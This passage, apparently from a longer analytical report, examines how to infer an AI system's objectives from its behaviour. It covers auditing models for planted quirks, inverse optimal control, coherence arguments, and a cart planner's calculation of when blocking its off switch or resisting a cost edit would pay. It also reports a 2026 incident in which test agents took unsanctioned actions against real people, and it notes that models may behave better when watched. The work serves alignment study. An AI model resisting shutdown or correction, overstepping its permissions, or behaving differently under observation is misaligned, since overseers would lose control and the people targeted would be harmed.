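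How easily auditors can find a planted behaviour also depends on how the model learned it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The study then trained 96 more models on answers from models with these quirks. One of the study's tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations. With this tool, an automated investigator identified the quirk 41% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16% of the time in those that had learned from another model's answers. Failing to find an objective is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one, even when the same tool has found that objective in a model that behaves similarly.

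*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tests intervention as well as detection. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, and found features that were much more active when the models pursued these objectives. Suppressing those features eliminated the planted behaviour, but suppressing them only while the model read the prompt had no effect.

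This shows that the features help produce the behaviour, but a feature that only makes the model mention mousse would pass the same test. The evidence for a goal would be stronger if the model predicted which arguments would persuade a particular customer and chose among them accordingly. If researchers could then edit the feature to favour a different dessert, the model should find new arguments for that dessert.

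## What an as-if objective tells us about a system's goals

Even when neither tests nor inspection can locate an objective inside a system, an observer may have a cost function that fits everything the system has done. That is enough to predict the system in familiar conditions. For example, if a cart behaves as if it minimised x² + u², an observer can work out its path from any starting point without knowing whether the cart stores the cost, the gains or neither. Any other cost that fits the same rule gives the same path, so the prediction doesn't depend on picking the right one.

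Predictions about unfamiliar conditions are riskier, because two cost functions can fit the same rule perfectly and still imply different actions once the usual action is blocked or a new one becomes available.

### Matched costs under new limits

Engineers face this problem when they turn an old controller into a planner. Suppose a factory has a well-tuned linear rule that ignores safety limits. Its engineers can find a cost for which the rule is optimal, give that cost to a model predictive controller and add the limits. The planner then follows the old rule unless a limit prevents it. Zanon and Bemporad proved their matching theorem for this purpose.

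One of their examples has three controls, which we can think of as motors pushing on the same object:

x₊ = −0.8x + 0.1(u₁ + u₂ + u₃)

The rule sets the pushes to −0.5x, −0.5x and −0.2x. From x = −1, this would take the object to 0.92. A new limit forbids any position above 0.7, so the three pushes have to add up to −1 instead of 1.2. Zanon and Bemporad compared planners with three different costs, all of which match the rule exactly when there is no limit:

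| What the planner minimises | Motor 1 | Motor 2 | Motor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three costs, without the limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Departures from the rule, all counted equally | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| The same, with motor 2 counted 100 times as much | −0.59 | 0.49 | −0.89 |
| A cost chosen for its numerical convenience | −0.28 | −0.29 | −0.42 |

With the limit in place, all three planners move the object to exactly 0.7, but one makes motor 2 push against the other two motors. Someone who had watched the old rule for years could not have predicted which motors would give way.

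Matched costs differ only in how they weight departures from the rule. A planner that meets a limit therefore stays as close to the rule as it can, and the weights determine which control departs from it most. With only one control, the weight is a single positive number, so it can't affect which plan is best. Two carts, one planning with x² + u² and the other with the trivial cost, would therefore respond identically to a wall, a speed limit or a cap on the motor's push, as long as both have to finish at the mark. To tell these costs apart, an experimenter would have to change the effect of a push, as with the device whose motor lost half its strength.

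A planner and a bare rule behave differently when limits apply. In another simulation by Zanon and Bemporad, a rule for an unstable plant broke limits on both its control and its output. Clipping the control to the permitted range left the plant unstable. A planner with a cost matched to the rule respected both limits, and acted exactly like the rule again once the limits no longer constrained it.

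Wahlgreen, Jørgensen and Zanon (2022), in *Model Predictive Control Tuning by Monte Carlo Simulation and Controller Matching*, found a similar advantage in a simulated chemical reactor. They tuned a rule to keep the temperature near 59.3 °C without changing the flow too abruptly, then built a planner with a matched cost. When they added a penalty for temperatures below 59 °C to the planner's cost, the reactor was out of range 0.044% of the time, compared with 12.18% under the rule. But by the measure used to tune the rule, the planner did about 22% worse, mostly because it changed the flow more. That measure was the rule's embedded objective, whereas the planner was minimising the matched cost plus the temperature penalty.

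A planner's state estimate causes a similar problem. Many controllers estimate the state of the plant from incomplete measurements. *Designing Output-Feedback Predictive Controllers by Reverse-Engineering Existing LTI Controllers* (Hartley and Maciejowski) shows how to split such a controller into an estimator and a rule that acts on the estimates. When the plant has more states than the controller, part of the estimate has no effect on the control, so the engineer can design that part freely without changing the behaviour. Once there are limits, the planner uses the whole estimate to predict whether it will break them, so the engineer's choice can affect the behaviour. To predict behaviour under new limits, an observer therefore needs to know the system's state estimate as well as its cost function.

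### Giving the objective to a stronger optimiser

Removing a limit can matter as much as adding one. Suppose a courier's van can't go faster than 60 mph, and on empty motorways the courier always drives at 60. This fits both a wish to arrive as soon as possible and a wish to drive at 70, because 60 is as close to 70 as the van can get. If engineers infer the first objective and give it to a self-driving car with a top speed of 150 mph, the car will drive at 150. The courier's behaviour contained no evidence against this objective, because both wishes lead to driving at 60 in the van.

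This difficulty generally arises when we infer what people want from what they do and then build a machine to do it better. A stronger optimiser is useful because it finds options that the person did not have or did not consider, but the person's behaviour gives the least evidence about the value of those options. The trivial cost function avoids this danger by penalising every departure from the person's habits. A machine that minimises it only imitates those habits, even where they have stopped working.

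Engineers can reduce the problem by observing people in more varied conditions, or by having the machine ask before acting when the competing objectives would lead to different actions. In the courier's case, one question about speeds above 60 would be enough.

### A criterion for human operators

Soon after Kalman published his theorem, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) tried to recover the objectives of people steering by hand, assuming that these people steered optimally. Their study for NASA, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, started from published formulas for how people in tracking experiments moved a control in response to an error on a display. Obermayer and Muckler then worked Kalman's method backwards to calculate how heavily each person must have weighted the error and its rates of change, relative to effort.

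In the simplest formula, the person moves the control towards g times the error, with a lag of T seconds. If K = g/T and a = 1/T, the weight on the squared error is

K(K + 2a)

This is positive for every positive K, so the method can't fail here. Anyone who pushes in the right direction comes out as optimal.

More complicated formulas failed. In one set, all eight solutions had a negative weight, which would mean that the person was trying to increase one of the quantities. The cart with gains of 1 and 1 had the same problem, because its cost rewarded speed. Obermayer and Muckler also found little consistency in the weights.

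Obermayer and Muckler considered several explanations. The operators might not have been optimal, or they might have minimised something other than squares, such as the absolute error, or responded to a quantity that the published formula left out. In one case, adding a moderate response to a further rate of change made all the weights positive. Obermayer and Muckler had also ignored the operators' reaction delay and excluded cross terms. They pointed out that experimenters usually gave only vague instructions to keep the error small, so different people may have pursued different objectives.

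The negative weights are evidence that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but they do not show which. Positive weights would not have confirmed that the operators were optimising. The study remains useful as an early example of a method that assumes optimisation, even though one might want to use it to show that optimisation is happening.

### The coherence argument

Some AI safety researchers have tried to infer goals from much less than a fitted cost. They argue that any sufficiently capable system will have goals, whatever its designers intended. The argument relies on the idea of a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. For example, someone who would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice and a third to swap juice for tea can end up with the original tea and three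 pence less. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is liable to choose dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not choose dominated strategies.
3. We will therefore be able to describe them as maximising expected utility.
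4. Agents of that kind have goals, and are likely to seek resources and to resist being shut down or modified.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 to the step from the third statement to the fourth. Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function may depend on the whole history of what the system observes and does. A robot that only twitches is optimal for a utility function that rewards each twitch at the moment it occurs, which is the trivial cost again. The person who pays three pence for their own tea may also be optimal, since they might value that exact sequence of trades. The third statement is therefore true of every system and doesn't distinguish capable systems from others.

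*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that this objection is technically sound, but replies that a utility function for the twitching robot is longer than the description "it twitches" and predicts no better. That seems right, and by the same standard a planner with a list of targets was a better description than a list of moves. But the reply changes the argument, because the evidence for a goal is now that the goal summarises the behaviour well, and a system could avoid every dominated strategy without having such a goal.

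The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the first premise. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he goes through the theorems that people usually cite for it and finds that none of them says what the argument needs:

- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It does not mention dominated strategies. Savage's theorem is similar, except that it also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences.
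- Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they only restrict an agent's beliefs.
- The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness, one of the four axioms, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley points out another possibility, which he calls a preferential gap. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If you still have no preference after the dollar is added, you have a preferential gap.

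An agent with gaps in its preferences can lose money. It might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, since it prefers neither option in either swap. It has then lost a dollar for nothing. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so after giving up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album. Thornley shows that this policy protects the agent from every such loss and never makes it act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices ahead. The agent therefore avoids dominated strategies even though its preferences do not fit expected utility.

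This is compatible with Shah's claim that every system maximises some utility, because Thornley and Shah apply utility to different things. Thornley starts with an agent's preferences between outcomes such as eggs and albums, and no utility function over those outcomes can represent a gap in the preferences. Shah starts with behaviour, and a utility function over whole histories can reward the agent for keeping the album after giving up the egg. Shah's claim therefore doesn't hold for utility functions over outcomes. It does hold for utility functions over histories, but only because they can fit any behaviour, so it tells us little about the system's goals.

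### What can be saved

The best reply to Shah is that only utilities over outcomes are relevant. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defines a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. If utility depends only on a person's final drink and amount of money, and more money is better, paying three pence for their own tea can't be optimal. Twitching is optimal only if nothing else the robot could do would lead to a better outcome. With utilities restricted to outcomes, avoiding dominated strategies does constrain behaviour.

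The theorems don't justify the restriction, so the justification has to come from facts about how people build and train AI systems. There are good reasons to expect the restriction to hold in many cases. Developers want systems that get results, and training that scores results will penalise a system that wastes effort returning to where it started. But these are reasons to believe that a system chooses based on outcomes. Coherence is the further requirement that its choices between outcomes fit together.

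Grace argues against Shah that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Such a force could, for example, act on a system that already cares about some outcomes and can change its own habits. If the system notices that two habits undo each other's results, it has a reason to change at least one. The twitching robot would have no such reason, because it doesn't care about any outcomes. Grace's claim is more plausible than the claim that coherence arguments prove a system will be goal-directed, but we would need to know how strong the force is compared with everything else that shapes the system.

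Another reply starts from competence instead of coherence. A system that handles many unfamiliar tasks may well have to search for good actions, like the robot with a thousand grids. This is a better reason to expect capable systems to plan than anything in the coherence theorems. But it doesn't show that the system has a lasting goal of its own, since a robot can search for a route to today's destination without having any goal for tomorrow.

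### Seeking resources and resisting change

The last step of the coherence argument is that systems with goals will seek resources and resist interference, because both help with almost any goal. An as-if objective is too weak to support this step. The thermostat behaves as if it minimised discomfort and switching, and unplugging it would be bad for that objective, but nobody expects it to resist being unplugged.

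An embedded objective can support a limited prediction that a system will seek resources. If grabbing resources helped a system do well during training, it may have learned to do so as a habit, and may continue in similar situations. From habit alone, it could not work out that a new kind of resource was useful. To predict that a system will find unfamiliar ways to gain resources or protect itself, we need reason to think that it uses an explicit objective to choose actions by their predicted consequences.

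A system that plans toward an objective will plan to acquire a resource or prevent its own shutdown only if its model includes the resource or the off switch, its available actions can affect it, and the objective favours doing so. A chess program searches through millions of positions for a win, but its model contains only the board, so it can't plan to stop anyone from turning off the computer.

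Whether the cart that searches through plans resists being switched off depends on the details of its objective. Suppose it is at rest one metre from the mark, someone is about to switch it off, and its model includes the switch, which it can block at a cost of 4. Getting to the mark costs √2, or about 1.4, so blocking the switch and continuing costs about 5.4 in total. If the cart is switched off, it stays where it is, and x² adds 1 to the cost every second. A cart that plans ten seconds ahead will therefore block the switch, while one that plans five seconds ahead will not.

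Now suppose the cost counts only while the cart is running. Being switched off then has a cost of zero, which is less than 1.4, so minimising the cost would favour it. During ordinary runs, the two versions of the cost are identical and produce the same behaviour, so watching the cart drive to the mark can't show whether it would prevent itself from being switched off or switch itself off.

Resistance to having the objective changed works in a similar way. If an engineer replaced u² with 4u² in the cart's cost function, the cart would move more gently, and its trip from one metre away would cost 1.625 instead of 1.414 under the old function. If the cart could predict the edit, judged it by its present cost function, and had only that one trip to make, it would accept a cost of up to 0.21 to prevent it. But the cart would resist only if its model included its own program. An ordinary model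 predictive controller models just the cart and the track, so an engineer can edit its cost function freely.

Incomplete preferences could also remove an agent's reason to resist being switched off. An agent with a preferential gap between running and being switched off would not prefer making some small sacrifice to keep running over being switched off, so its preferences would not require it to make that sacrifice.

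### Reading motives from an incident

An incident in July 2026 gave researchers an urgent reason to ask such questions about AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents' cybersecurity skills with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the technical report, which counts 19 instances in 122 attempts at two of the institute's challenges. These actions failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

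One innocent explanation is that the agents thought everything they encountered was part of the exercise. Investigators could test this by replaying such a scenario in a sealed simulation and telling the model that the target is a real, unrelated person. If the model then attacked less often, it would be likely that the agents had mistaken the target for part of the exercise.

If the model attacked just as often, we still wouldn't know why. It might be pursuing the task and giving little weight to the person, or it might be following a routine learned in training exercises without weighing anything. It might also be discounting what the investigators told it, since their statement could be part of the test.

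Changing what the attack achieves would help to show whether the model is pursuing the task or following a routine. A model that attacked the person to complete the task should stop once it learned that attacking could not help, while one following a routine might carry on. This test uses the same reasoning as the experiments with rats and devalued food, and it has the same weakness, because the model has to believe what it learns.

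Good behaviour in a replay would also be ambiguous, because the model could care about the people affected or could behave better when it suspects that someone is watching. These two objectives lead to the same actions in every test that the model recognises as a test.
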